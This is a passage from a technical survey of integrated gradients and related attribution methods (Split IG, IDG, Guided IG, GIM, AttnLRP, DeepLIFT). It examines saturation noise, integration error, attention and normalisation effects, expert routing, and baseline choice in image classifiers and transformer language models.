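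Replacing the ripple with $3(x_1 - x_2)$ would give the same gradients on the path and therefore the same IG scores. Those scores would be reasonable for the new function, because setting $x_1$ to zero would lower its output by 3. IG cannot distinguish the two functions because it uses gradients only from the path, but a deletion test can because it measures the output off the path.

IG can also give every input feature a score of zero when the function is flat along the path. In Pramanik and colleagues' example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2)$, the function is zero along the whole path from the baseline $(-1,-1)$ to the input $(0,0)$, so IG fails just as the plain gradient does. Completeness still holds, because the output is the same at both ends.

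### Measurements on image classifiers

Miglani and colleagues measured how much the flat part of the path contributes. They split the path at $\alpha^*$, the first point where the output has completed a chosen fraction $\psi$ of its total change. Left IG integrates the gradients from the baseline to $\alpha^*$, and Right IG integrates them from $\alpha^*$ to the input. The two add up to ordinary IG. By completeness, the Left IG scores sum to $\psi$ times the total output change, and the Right IG scores sum to the rest. As a remedy, they propose Split IG, which keeps only the left part.

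They tested three ImageNet classifiers on 2,500 images, using an all-zero baseline, 200 steps and the logit of the labelled class. They compared the two parts by their L2 norms and by cosine similarity, which is 1 for scores that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right/left norm ratio, split at 90% | 2.48 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
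| Right/left norm ratio, split at 95% | 2.08 | 1.45 | 1.22 |
| Right/left norm ratio, split at 99% | 1.57 | 1.05 | 0.76 |
| Average $\alpha^*$ at 90% | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Average $\alpha^*$ at 99% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Cosine similarity at 90%, left and right | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Cosine similarity at 90%, left and full IG | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity at 90%, right and full IG | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

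In Inception-v3, the part of the path after the 99% point accounts for 1% of the output change, yet its scores have a norm 1.57 times that of the scores from the earlier part. Full IG also resembles the later part more than the earlier part in all three networks. One reason is that the flat part is long. After the 90% split, it covers 72% of the path in Inception-v3, or 2.6 times the length of the rest, which is close to the norm ratio of 2.48. Length doesn't explain everything, because in VGG-19 the scores from the last 24% of the path have a norm 0.76 times that of the scores from the first 76%.

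Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, found that gradients in the flat part of the path tend to correlate from one point to the next, so they accumulate, whereas averaging would remove most of them if their directions were random. For one photograph, the output hardly changed between $\alpha$ = 0.3 and 1, but the gradients stayed large throughout, which suggests that points very close to the path have much higher or lower outputs, as in the ripple example.

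Miglani and colleagues also tested whether the left part gives a better explanation, since large scores from a flat stretch could still be informative. They deleted pixels in steps of 10%, once starting with the highest-scored and once with the lowest-scored, and measured the area between the two output curves. An area of zero would mean the ranking carries no information. To measure stability, they added small random changes to each image and recorded the largest relative change in the scores.

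| Split at 90% | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area, Left IG (higher is better) | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Deletion area, full IG | 0.249 | 0.146 | 0.128 |
| Deletion area, Right IG | 0.157 | 0.088 | 0.081 |
| Sensitivity, Left IG (lower is better) | 0.534 | 0.771 | 0.597 |
| Sensitivity, full IG | 0.571 | 0.807 | 0.712 |
| Sensitivity, Right IG | 0.671 | 0.915 | 0.896 |

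Dropping the flat part gave consistent but moderate gains, raising the deletion area by 11 to 17% and lowering the sensitivity by 5 to 16%. Right IG, which uses only the flat part, still scored well above zero, so that part contains some signal along with the noise.

All these results concern logits. Explaining a probability instead can reduce the noise, because the factor $p(1-p)$ that shrinks a single gradient also shrinks the noisy gradients near the end of an IG path. This helps little if the probability levels off at, say, 0.6, because the factor there is 0.24, close to its maximum of 0.25.

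### Reweighting the path

Split IG makes a hard cut at a threshold that someone has to choose. Integrated Decision Gradients (IDG), which Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, introduced, weights each gradient by how fast the output is changing at that point:

$$\mathrm{IDG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{dS}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Gradients from a perfectly flat stretch get a weight of zero. Because the steep part may be short, the method first evaluates the output at $N$ evenly spaced points, then places $M$ gradient evaluations mostly where the output rose. Walker and colleagues recommend $N = M$ and use 50 of each, so the first step adds 50 forward passes.

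On 5,000 ImageNet images and a ResNet-101 classifier, IDG had a deletion score of 0.108 (lower is better), compared with 0.148 for Split IG and 0.181 for IG. IDG also came first on two other classifiers and on three insertion tests. In a separate comparison, weighting alone improved IG's deletion score from 0.167 to 0.135, and better-placed steps alone improved it to 0.146. Placing the steps better therefore gave about two thirds as much improvement as the weighting, although Walker and colleagues credit the weighting for the method's success. Some of plain IG's apparent noise at 50 steps may have been integration error.

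IDG assumes that the informative gradients are where the output changes fastest. Its formula has two less obvious consequences. Where the output falls along the path, the weight is negative and reverses the sign of every contribution, so a feature that pulls the output down gets a positive score. The scores also sum to

$$\sum_j \mathrm{IDG}_j = \int_0^1 \left(\frac{dS}{d\alpha}\right)^2 d\alpha$$

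which generally differs from the output change. Walker and colleagues argue that completeness holds if the output never decreases. The example function without its ripple is a counterexample. It never decreases on the path and rises by 1, but its IDG scores sum to 4.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) describes a newer method that divides the output change at each step among the features. Their shares come from a softmax over the squared gradients divided by a temperature $\tau$. The shares sum to 1, so the scores add up to the full output change, and a step where the output stays constant contributes nothing. But all the shares are positive, so features cannot get opposite signs at the same step. A higher temperature makes the scores more stable by making the shares more equal, which eventually removes the differences an explanation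 is supposed to show. On image classifiers, the method was on average about 47 times as stable as the next-best one, but its average lead on insertion and deletion tests was only 0.44%.

### Bending the path

Guided IG, proposed by Kapishnikov and colleagues, changes the path that integrated gradients follows from the baseline to the input. At each step, it considers the features that have not yet reached their input values and moves only the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients towards the input. Features with large gradients stay where they are until their gradients shrink or no other features remain. Completeness still holds, because it holds for any path between the two endpoints.

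Kapishnikov and colleagues measured this noise with closed paths from an image through two random points and back. Averaged over all such paths, each pixel's score should be zero. The mean squared error of Guided IG was 3.6 to 5.2 times smaller than that of IG. Guided IG also matched human outlines of objects in ImageNet better than IG did, with a score of 0.712 instead of 0.655 for one classifier. On retina scans, however, it scored 0.619, compared with 0.833 for IG. Forcing its path to return to the straight line at 20 points raised the score to 0.863. This suggests that the path can stray too far from the straight line, and the right number of anchor points depends on the data.

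Later tests of whether Guided IG is more faithful than IG gave conflicting results. Walker and colleagues found that it beat IG on deletion for all three of their classifiers, while Myana and colleagues found it worse than IG for all six of theirs. Both groups tested a ResNet-101, but with different deletion procedures and numbers of steps. Guided IG is also slower because each step depends on the previous one. IG's points are fixed in advance, so a computer can process them in parallel.

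*IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) replaces both the path and the baseline. It needs a reference example from a different class, such as a question about a person when the input is a question about a place. Starting from the input, it takes small steps that each bring the model's internal representation closer to that of the reference. The last point it reaches becomes the baseline. The method then multiplies each step by the gradient of the output at that step and adds up the products. The path leaves the flat region quickly because it follows the features that separate the two examples.

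IG² scores depend on the choice of reference class and on the step size. Small steps leave parts of the object without a score, and large ones bring back noise. Zhuo and Ge usually average over about 10 references, which requires about 20 times as many gradient calculations as IG and takes 10 to 20 times as long. On ImageNet, IG² improved the deletion score from 0.205 to 0.115.

They also ran a small test on text, using a convolutional network that sorts questions into six types.

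| Question classification | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| IG, zero baseline | 0.937 | 0.159 |
| Guided IG, zero baseline | 0.938 | 0.156 |
| Straight paths from real questions | 0.940 | 0.141 |
| IG² | 0.942 | 0.140 |

Nearly all the gain in deletion came from using real questions as baselines, and bending the path added almost nothing. The network was not a transformer and the longest question had 37 words, so the test provides little evidence about long prompts. Other researchers have built paths for text from real words, which mainly addresses unnatural inputs between the baseline and the prompt.

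These remedies behave differently on the ripple example. Without the ripple, each feature's score would be 0.5. The Guided IG figures are for very small steps, and the entropy-regularized ones use $\tau = 3$, which worked for several of the image classifiers.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 3.5 | −2.5 | 1 |
| Split IG, 90% | 1.125 | −0.225 | 0.9 |
| IDG | 5 | −1 | 4 |
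| Entropy-regularized IG | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1 |
| Guided IG | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

The three reweighting methods discard all or most of the gradients from the flat stretch, but they keep the gradients from where the output is rising, and the ripple distorts those too. Guided IG does well because it lets the values of the two features differ slightly, which moves its path to a region where the ripple has almost no slope. In a network with thousands of dimensions, nothing guarantees that such a region exists nearby.

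### Noise or too few steps?

Unlike saturation noise, integration error occurs when the gradient changes sharply between two sampled points and the finite sum misses the change. Adding steps corrects this error but leaves saturation noise unchanged. In the ripple example, the slopes of 3 and −3 are constant along the path, so adding steps would not change the scores of 3.5 and −2.5.

Integrated gradients (IG) can need many integration steps on language models. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) cites a range of 20 to 1,000 steps for transformers. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried between 100 and 1,500 steps on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The completeness residual levelled off at around 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral. Qwen converged more slowly, so the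 paper used 1,000 steps for it. The number of steps can change a study's conclusion. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) used IG to compare attributions inside a language model and measured a difference in similarity of 0.06 with one step, 0.10 with three, 0.31 with four, and between 0.26 and 0.29 with five to seven.

Token rankings may converge before the attribution scores do. Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *XU-RS*, attributed a language-model classifier's uncertainty to its input tokens using a variant of IG that samples points and baselines at random. When they increased the number of samples in four test cases, the token rankings barely changed, with a median correlation of 0.995. But the median residual was 0.065, well above their limit of 0.01. Ordinary IG with densely spaced points reduced the residual to about 0.00001 for one type of baseline.

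Miglani and colleagues advise plotting both the output and the size of the gradient along the path. Integrated gradients already computes both at every step, so the plots need almost no extra computation.

| Check | Too few steps | Saturation noise |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness residual | Usually large, shrinks with more steps | Can be zero |
| Scores after doubling the steps | Change | Stay the same |
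| Output along the path | Jumps between neighbouring points | Flat for a long stretch |
| Gradient size along the path | Changes sharply between neighbouring points | Stays high where the output is flat |

Both problems can occur together, so it makes sense to increase the number of steps first and look for saturation noise once the scores have settled. If the residual stays large as steps are added, the function may have jumps, as it can in models that route tokens to different expert subnetworks. Large gradients on a flat stretch suggest noise but don't prove it, because two tokens may really push the output in opposite directions. Comparing Left IG with full IG on a deletion test helps show whether the flat stretch adds noise or information.

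### Evidence from language models

Miglani and colleagues studied only image classifiers. No one appears to have made the equivalent measurement on a language model, so the claim that the flat end of the path dominates token attributions is an inference from images. The closest evidence, from Liu and colleagues, suggests that the opposite end dominates.

Liu and colleagues used integrated gradients (IG) to explain a logit for a prompt whose decisive word was "Columbia", and plotted each token's gradient at several points between an all-zero baseline and the prompt. Near the baseline, at $\alpha$ of about 0.01, the gradients were large and fell almost entirely on the first few tokens. They attribute this to attention sinks, transformers' tendency to attend to the earliest tokens regardless of their content. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients.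 The gradients near the baseline dominated the total, so IG gave the early tokens too much weight and obscured "Columbia".

This is one example, and the plot doesn't show whether the logit was flat where the gradients were large. If the pattern is common, though, Split IG would be the wrong remedy, because it keeps the start of the path and discards the end. Liu and colleagues also score each token by an L2 norm, so opposite gradients within one embedding don't cancel as they would in a signed sum. Even a signed sum over each embedding wouldn't cancel opposite contributions from different tokens.

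Their deletion tests on six models suggest that averaging along the path often doesn't help. On LAMBADA, 20-step IG never did better than gradient times input, which uses a single gradient. More negative scores are better, and the largest gaps were for Gemma-3 1B, where IG scored −0.69 against −1.56 for gradient times input, and LLaMA-3.2 3B, where it scored −0.69 against −1.12. When they replaced tokens with padding instead of zero vectors, the gap for Gemma-3 1B disappeared, but the one for LLaMA-3.2 3B grew to −0.77 against −1.32. IG did clearly better only on translation with Gemma-3 4B.

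Twenty steps may be too few for a path with such large gradients near its start. The larger Llama model in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* needed about 500, although with a different baseline. Part of IG's poor performance could therefore be integration error. Repeating the comparison with several hundred steps would show how much.

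## Where gradients mislead inside the transformer

A transformer uses softmax at its output and inside every attention head, so explaining a logit instead of a probability removes only one source of saturation. Normalisation layers and the routing of tokens in mixture-of-experts models distort gradients in other ways. Most remedies change how gradients pass backwards through these parts, but DeepLIFT replaces local gradients with measured differences.

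### Saturated attention

An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector for each token it can see, which gives every token $j$ an attention score $s_j$. Softmax turns the scores into weights $a_j$ that sum to 1. The head then outputs the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors, $y = \sum_k a_k v_k$. As at the output, the derivative of weight $k$ with respect to score $j$ is $a_k(\mathbf{1}[k=j] - a_j)$, so

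$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_j} = \sum_k a_k(\mathbf{1}[k=j] - a_j)\,v_k = a_j v_j - a_j\sum_k a_k v_k = a_j\,(v_j - y)$$

Raising token $j$'s attention score moves the attention output $y$ towards that token's value $v_j$. If one token takes nearly all the weight, the gradient with respect to every score is close to zero, because $y$ nearly equals that token's value and every other token has a weight close to zero. The gradient also vanishes when several tokens share the weight but have the same value, because $y$ then equals that value.

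The table gives an example of each case. Removing a token here means setting its attention score to minus infinity, so that softmax divides its weight among the remaining tokens.

| | One dominant token | Two redundant tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 |
| Values | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Output | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gradient for the first token's score | 0.0196 | 0.0098 |
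| Change after removing the first token | −0.98 | −0.019 |
| Change after removing the first two | −0.98 | −0.98 |

Removing one token reveals the dominant token that the gradient misses, but it doesn't reveal the redundant tokens, because when one is removed, its weight shifts to the other. The relative sizes of the gradients are also misleading in the redundant case. The third token has only 2% of the weight, but its gradient is −0.0196, twice the size of either of the others.

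A token still gets credit for the information that the head copies from it, because the derivative of the output with respect to a value vector is the attention weight, which is 0.49 for each redundant token. But credit for directing the head's attention fades. Suppose a prompt contains a question about a dog's colour, and a head copies "black" from the text. "Black" gets credit through its value vector, but "colour" affected this head only through the query, so its credit approaches zero as the head's attention weight on "black" approaches 1.

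Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, repair the dominant-token case. They want to know which internal components matter, and the direct way to find out is activation patching. This replaces one activation with its value from another prompt, reruns the rest of the model and measures the change in the output. Attribution patching estimates the same change without the rerun, by multiplying the difference in the activation by the gradient, and it therefore misses queries and keys in saturated heads. The fix recomputes the attention weights exactly with the new query or key and uses the gradient only from there on:

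$$\hat I = \sum_k \big(a_k^{\text{new}} - a_k\big)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_k}$$

If a new key leaves the dominant token with no weight, the weights change by −0.98, 0.49 and 0.49. Multiplying these changes by the values 1, 0 and 0 and adding the results gives −0.98, which is the correct change. With redundant tokens, the formula gives −0.019, which is the correct effect of removing one token but doesn't measure the combined effect of the two.

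The fix takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all queries and keys combined. Kramár and colleagues compared estimated and true effects in Pythia language models with up to 12 billion parameters, using prompts such as one that asks which country Barcelona is in, with Beijing replacing Barcelona. Plain attribution patching missed many important queries and keys, often ones whose replacement changed the attention weights a lot. Recomputing the softmax recovered most of them. The experiment scored components at each position, so it doesn't show how much the fix would improve scores for input tokens.

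The full method, AtP\*, also addresses cancellation. Suppose a component raises the target score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, for a net effect of 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the reduction by only 5%, the estimated net effect is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true one. AtP\* blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute estimates, which makes an accidental cancellation less likely to hide a component. This takes an extra backward pass for each layer.

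### Self-repair and GIM

In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call the redundant-token case "attention self-repair". They compare it to Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad, in which two soldiers shoot and either shot alone would be fatal.

To see how common this is, they took the most influential 1% of attention weights and looked for heads in which at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal effects on the output. Every input contained such cases, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. Ablating the two largest attention scores together consistently had a larger effect than the two separate ablations combined. The counts depend on the thresholds, but the gap between joint and separate effects is direct evidence that redundancy hides influence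 in real models.

Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), leaves the forward pass alone and makes three changes to backpropagation.

GIM's new change is a higher softmax temperature. GIM recomputes the attention weights with the scores divided by 2 and uses these flatter weights to calculate the softmax gradient. In the redundant example, the weights become 0.454, 0.454 and 0.092, and the gradient for each redundant token rises from 0.0098 to 0.042, or to 0.021 if the implementation also divides the derivative by the temperature. The third token's gradient grows in proportion, so it is still twice as large as each redundant token's. In this example, the change strengthens the credit that flows through queries and keys relative to other routes, but it doesn't correct the ranking within the head.

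GIM also holds the denominator of each normalisation layer constant. To correct double counting, it halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. In an example from Edin and colleagues, an input of 3 gives a query of $4 \times 3 = 12$ and a key of $5 \times 3 = 15$. Their product is 180, which would fall to zero if the input were set to zero. But gradient times input gives $3 \times (4 \times 15 + 12 \times 5) = 360$, because it counts the input's full effect once through the query and again through the key.

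They tested GIM on seven instruction-tuned models and six datasets of questions, factual claims, reviews and social media posts. Comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction falls after removing the highest-scored tokens, and sufficiency measures how much it falls when only those tokens remain. AttnLRP, a method with its own backpropagation rules, was not available for the two Gemma models, so the averages below cover the other five models, or 30 combinations of model and dataset.

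| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| IG | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| AttnLRP | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| GIM | 0.69 | 0.36 |

GIM and AttnLRP score far above the other methods and close to each other. GIM had the better comprehensiveness in 17 combinations and AttnLRP in 9, with 4 ties. IG's average is low in large part because of one model, Qwen-2.5 1.5B, on which it scored between 0.00 and 0.03 for five of the six datasets. Without that model, IG averages 0.48 and gradient times input averages 0.45.

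The paper's ablation, averaged over five models including the smaller Gemma, suggests that attention self-repair explains little of GIM's success at scoring tokens.

| Version of GIM | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the higher temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without the frozen normaliser | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halving | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from the two changes that earlier methods had introduced, and the new one adds little. The new change may matter more for finding important components, the paper's main subject, but Edin and colleagues ran the ablation only on token scores because that took less compute. On a benchmark for finding components, GIM averaged 2.13 on a metric that accounts for the sign of the scores, compared with 1.56 for a leading method based on IG. The two did about equally well on a metric that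 ignores signs.

They also point out that the joint effect isn't always the right quantity. It is appropriate if a change to the prompt would affect all the redundant attention scores at once, which GIM assumes without testing it. Dividing by exactly 2 is also a simplification, because a component may influence the query much more than the key.

### Normalisation cancels scale

Normalisation layers keep the size of a model's internal vectors under control. RMSNorm, a common version, divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight $\gamma_j$:

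$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{m + \epsilon}}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. On the IG path from an all-zero baseline, the embedding is $\alpha x$ instead of $x$, so the output becomes

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\alpha x)_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{\alpha x_j}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 m + \epsilon}}$$

Once $\alpha^2 m$ is much larger than $\epsilon$, the two factors of $\alpha$ cancel. The first layer then receives almost the same input at $\alpha$ = 0.5 as at $\alpha$ = 1, so nearly all the change in its input happens close to the baseline.

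How close depends on the length of the embedding. An embedding with 4,096 coordinates has a length of 1.28 if their typical size is 0.02, and 64 if it is 1. The table shows where on the path the normalised vector reaches half and 90% of its final length, and how much of its total change a 20-step IG sum would recover.

| Typical coordinate | $\epsilon$ | Half at $\alpha$ = | 90% at $\alpha$ = | Recovered with 20 steps |
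|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.090 | 0.31 | 84% |
| 0.02 | $10^{-6}$ | 0.029 | 0.10 | 51% |
| 1 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.0018 | 0.0065 | 0.5% |

In the last row, almost all of the change happens before the first sampled point at $\alpha$ = 0.05. Liu and colleagues observed large gradients near $\alpha$ = 0.01, which fits this pattern, although they attributed those gradients to attention sinks. More steps, or steps concentrated near the baseline, would reduce the error. The rest of the path is not completely flat, because the embedding also bypasses the normalisation layer and is added directly to the running sum, so its size relative to what the layers add keeps changing up to $\alpha$ = 1.

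Gradient times input has the same problem at the end of the path. Its signed sum measures how the output responds to scaling the embedding up or down, and normalisation removes most of that response. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proved this in *XAI for Transformers* for LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean. The input scores add up to only $\epsilon/(\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x])$ of the total for the outputs, or about one millionth when the variance is 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$.

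This may help explain why the signed sum did much worse than the norm in the planted-token experiment on BERT, which normalises its embeddings before the first layer.

### Freezing the normaliser

Ali and colleagues' remedy is to treat the denominator as a constant when computing gradients. The layer then behaves like multiplication by a fixed number and preserves the total of the scores. In code, this means detaching the denominator from the gradient calculation and running ordinary gradient times input, so it adds no computation.

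The frozen version ignores that removing one contribution rescales the others. Suppose two layers contribute 3 and 4 to different coordinates of a two-dimensional vector. RMSNorm turns $(3, 4)$ into about $(0.85, 1.13)$. Removing the 4 shrinks the denominator, so the remaining coordinate grows from 0.85 to 1.41. With the denominator frozen, the predicted value stays at 0.85. The resulting score describes what each part contributes before the network rescales everything, which can differ from what a deletion test measures.

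The method must also cover every normalisation layer. *HiLRP* (2026), a study of attribution in image transformers, warns that a layer left with its ordinary gradient can force each token's scores to sum to exactly zero. The software raises no error when this happens, and the usual way of patching normalisation layers misses some of those in a popular library of image models.

Ali and colleagues also treat the attention weights as constants, so each head becomes a fixed weighted average. This avoids saturation by giving tokens no credit for directing attention. In the earlier example, "black" would keep its credit and "colour" would get none through that head, however important it was.

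### AttnLRP

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the attention weights in the calculation. It belongs to a family of methods called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which start with the target score at the output and divide it among the inputs of each layer in turn until they reach the tokens. The amount a unit receives is its relevance. Each type of operation needs its own rule for dividing the score.

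| Operation | How AttnLRP passes relevance back |
|---|---|
| Linear layer | In proportion to each input's contribution |
| Function of one number, such as ReLU | Unchanged |
| Normalisation | Unchanged, as with a frozen denominator |
| Product of two inputs | Half to each |
| Softmax | Gradient times input |

Saturated attention doesn't stop the calculation, because the rule for products always sends half of a head's relevance to the value vectors. In the redundant-token example, the head's output is 0.98, so 0.49 goes to the values, or 0.245 for each redundant token. The other 0.49 goes to the attention weights. If the attention scores are 3.2, 3.2 and 0, the softmax rule passes on only 0.031 of that 0.49, and a constant term absorbs the remaining 94%.

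AttnLRP's softmax rule therefore does not satisfy completeness. Achtibat and colleagues justify the constant term by noting that softmax returns equal weights, not zeros, when all its inputs are zero. When they tried rules that preserve the total, relevance in a Llama 2 example grew to around $10^{15}$, whereas with AttnLRP it stayed between −4 and 4.

The test of the methods on Llama 2 7B replaces token embeddings with zeros, starting with either the least or the most relevant tokens. A method's score is the average logit in the first case minus the average logit in the second, so higher is better and random rankings score about zero. CP-LRP is the method of Ali and colleagues.

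| Method | Film reviews | Next word on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| IG, 20 steps | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention weights combined with gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP needs only one backward pass and does clearly better than IG, although IG used only 20 steps, so integration error may explain part of the gap. The comparison with CP-LRP depends on which version of CP-LRP is used. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations applied the LRP rules only inside attention blocks and not to the activation functions elsewhere in the network.

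A more basic weakness is that AttnLRP's scores depend on the order in which the software multiplies. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with $x_1 x_2 x_3$ for the values 2, 3 and 4. If the network first multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$, the half-and-half rule splits the output of 24 into 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. IG would give the same scores in both cases, because the function and its gradients don't change. In the paper's experiments, changing the order of multiplication also changed AttnLRP's scores in small attention networks without softmax, trained on handwritten digits.

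They also compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP with leave-one-out, a form of occlusion. CP-LRP agreed more closely with leave-one-out on BERT, mostly because it ignores the softmax in the middle and later layers. They suggest that the softmax rule spreads relevance over tokens with no influence when attention is uniform, and that a local slope cannot predict the large change from removing a token. But a method that disagrees with leave-one-out may still be right, since leave-one-out gives each important token only 0.019 in the redundant-token example. AttnLRP did better on tests that remove many tokens in turn.

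### Finite differences instead of slopes

All these methods still use local slopes somewhere. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, introduced, replaces them with differences from a reference input, which plays the same role as IG's baseline. The model runs once on the real input and once on the reference. For a function with a single input, DeepLIFT replaces the derivative with the ratio of the two changes:

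$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x} = \frac{y - y_{\text{ref}}}{x - x_{\text{ref}}}$$

These ratios, called multipliers, combine from layer to layer by the same chain rule as derivatives. An input's score is its final multiplier times its difference from the reference, and the scores satisfy completeness.

The sigmoid example $\sigma(10(x_1 + x_2) - 5)$ shows DeepLIFT's advantage over the gradient. Between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the sigmoid's argument rises by 20 and its output by 0.9933, so its multiplier is 0.9933/20, or 0.0497. The sigmoid's derivative at $(1,1)$ is only 0.0000003. Each input has a weight of 10 and changes by 1, so its score is ten times the multiplier, or 0.497. IG gives the same score, but DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass.

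DeepLIFT's ratio of output change to input change fully determines the attribution only when a function has one input. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$, DeepLIFT's basic rule gives all the credit to the smaller number, as integrated gradients (IG) does, and Shrikumar and colleagues propose a second rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately. Attention adds products and softmax, which the original rules don't cover. If two factors go from 0 to 3 and from 0 to 4, their product rises by 12, but changing either one alone leaves it at 0, so an attribution method still needs a rule for dividing the 12 between them.

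DeepLIFT did no better overall than gradient times input in Edin and colleagues' tests, so measuring differences is not enough on its own to produce faithful scores in a transformer. Later work has returned to the idea, including DeltaTrace, which extends finite differences to whole responses.

### Expert routing

Mixture-of-experts models replace part of a layer's computation with many subnetworks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. A router scores the experts for each token, selects the highest-scoring ones and weights their outputs. These weights change smoothly with the input, but the selection changes abruptly, so the gradient doesn't capture the effect of switching experts.

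Suppose a model uses one expert that computes $x$ when the input is below 0.5 and another that computes $3x$ when it is above. As the input goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 3, including a jump from 0.5 to 1.5 at the switch. IG averages a slope of 1 over the first half and 3 over the second, which gives a score of 2. It misses the jump of 1, however many steps it uses. If the model keeps the second expert along the whole path, the slope is always 3 and IG returns the full change of 3.

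Nguyen ran this comparison on OLMoE-1B-7B, an open mixture-of-experts model, using 60 factual questions. Nguyen applied IG with an all-zero baseline to the logits of tokens in the model's short answers. In one setting, the router selected experts again at every point on the path. In the other, it kept the experts selected for the real input, but the weights on them could vary. The table gives the median completeness residual as a percentage of the change in the logit.

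| Steps | Routing recomputed | Routing frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

Freezing the routing lowered the residual for all 60 questions at 50 steps and for 57 at 200 steps. With recomputed routing, the residual did not fall steadily as the number of steps increased, since it was 56% with only 20 steps. A check on a linear model gave the exact scores, so a programming error is unlikely. Pilot runs on Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral showed the same general pattern, but neither frozen nor recomputed routing reached a low, stable residual there.

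The remaining 17% shows that routing isn't the only source of error. RMSNorm may also contribute, because it causes sharp changes near a zero baseline. Freezing the routing also changes what the scores explain. Along the path, the model uses experts it would not have chosen for those inputs, and a token gets no credit for influencing which experts the router selects.

The rankings could still be useful when the residual was large. Nguyen changed up to 12 tokens in order of their scores and compared the result with five random orders. The IG ranking beat the random ones for 91% of the explained tokens on deletion and 78% on insertion. The correlation between the residual and the size of this advantage was −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion, so a larger residual was only weakly associated with a worse ranking.

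Beating a random order is only weak evidence that a ranking is good, and the experiment doesn't show whether freezing the routing also improves the rankings. Still, because the correlation is weak, an analyst can't use the residual to decide which rankings to trust. A large residual is a reason to distrust the size of the scores, but only a test that alters the tokens can check their order.

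## Why the scores depend on the baseline

Integrated gradients (IG) explains the change in the target score between the baseline and the real input. A different baseline gives IG a different change to explain, so the attribution scores can be very different even when they are computed exactly. Take the product $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. The gradient for each input is the value of the other input. On the path from $(0,0)$, both values rise from 0 to 1 and average one half, so each input scores one half. On the path from $(1,0)$, $x_1$ stays at 1, so $x_1$ scores 0 and $x_2$ scores 1.

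| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 5) | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every row is correct, but each measures the change in output from a different baseline. The scores from $(0,0)$ divide the credit for having both inputs instead of neither. The scores from $(1,0)$ show what $x_2$ adds when $x_1$ is already present. From $(-1,-1)$, the output has no net change to explain.

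Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline at which the output is near zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the whole output. Many baselines meet this condition, and they can give different scores. The output is exactly zero at the baselines in the first four rows, yet the scores differ, and even the sign of $x_2$'s score changes.

### Tokens that match the baseline

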